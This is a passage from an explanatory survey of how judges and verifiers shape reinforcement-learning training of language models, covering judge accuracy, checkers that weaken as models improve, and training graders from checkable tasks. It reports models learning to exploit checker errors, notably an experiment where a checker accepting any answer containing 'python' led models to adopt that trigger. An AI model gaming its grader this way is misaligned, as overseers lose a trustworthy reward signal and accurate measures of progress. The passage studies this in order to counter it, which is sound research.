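Even $J$ doesn't explain the failure at 81%. If half the answers were right, that accuracy would mean a $J$ of 0.62, and the theory of random errors predicts that the model would improve. The judges' errors probably followed patterns that the model could learn to exploit. Other results in the survey also suggest that a judge's accuracy doesn't fully determine how well it trains a model. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard answer matcher but raised the trained model's score by just 0.8 points, and a checklist judge trained better models than specialised graders that were more accurate on a benchmark.

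A checker that is good enough at the start may become inadequate as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both models, its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. An outside checker therefore needs to be measured again on each new version of the model, just as self-grading does.

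### When the model can trigger the checker's errors

Occasional accurate checks work less well against an error that the model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one while training models on decimal sums. When the fault normally caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the model improving, though more slowly.

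When the faulty checker accepted any answer containing "python", a true check every tenth step only slowed the collapse. A true check every second step prevented it, but this meant checking half of all the training answers.

Even then, the model usually kept the habit. It learned to include the trigger and also do the arithmetic correctly, and the perfect checker did not penalise correct answers that contained the trigger. The faulty checker eventually accepted every answer, so its steps gave GRPO no learning signal, and from then on the model learned only from the true checks. The faulty checker's reward also no longer measured the model's progress. Removing the habit would require repairing that checker or penalising the trigger separately.

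### Using checkable work to train the grader

An outside check can also train the grader, which then judges work that nothing else can check. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grades its own open-ended answers, and Moonshot kept updating that grader on tasks with checkable results. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a similar idea to written proofs. A second model judges the criticism from DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, and that model learned from human feedback, according to *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*.

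*LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the human labels with Lean's checks. A language model writes each step of a proof in ordinary language and in Lean's formal language. Lean checks the formal version, and the result becomes the label for the ordinary-language version. A verifier trained on these labels can then judge proofs written entirely in words. The labels are reliable only to the extent that the two versions match, since Lean can accept a formal step whose ordinary-language version is flawed.

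These recipes depend on the grader's skill carrying over from checked work to unchecked work. It is safer to let the model criticise itself freely and keep an answer key for the final reward, which raised first-try accuracy in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. The gains were larger after up to 20 rounds of revision. A model trained only to answer reached 30.4%, one that had practised with its own criticism reached 39.4%, and one that had practised with the trained critic reached 43.3%, so most of the gain came without an outside check on the criticism.
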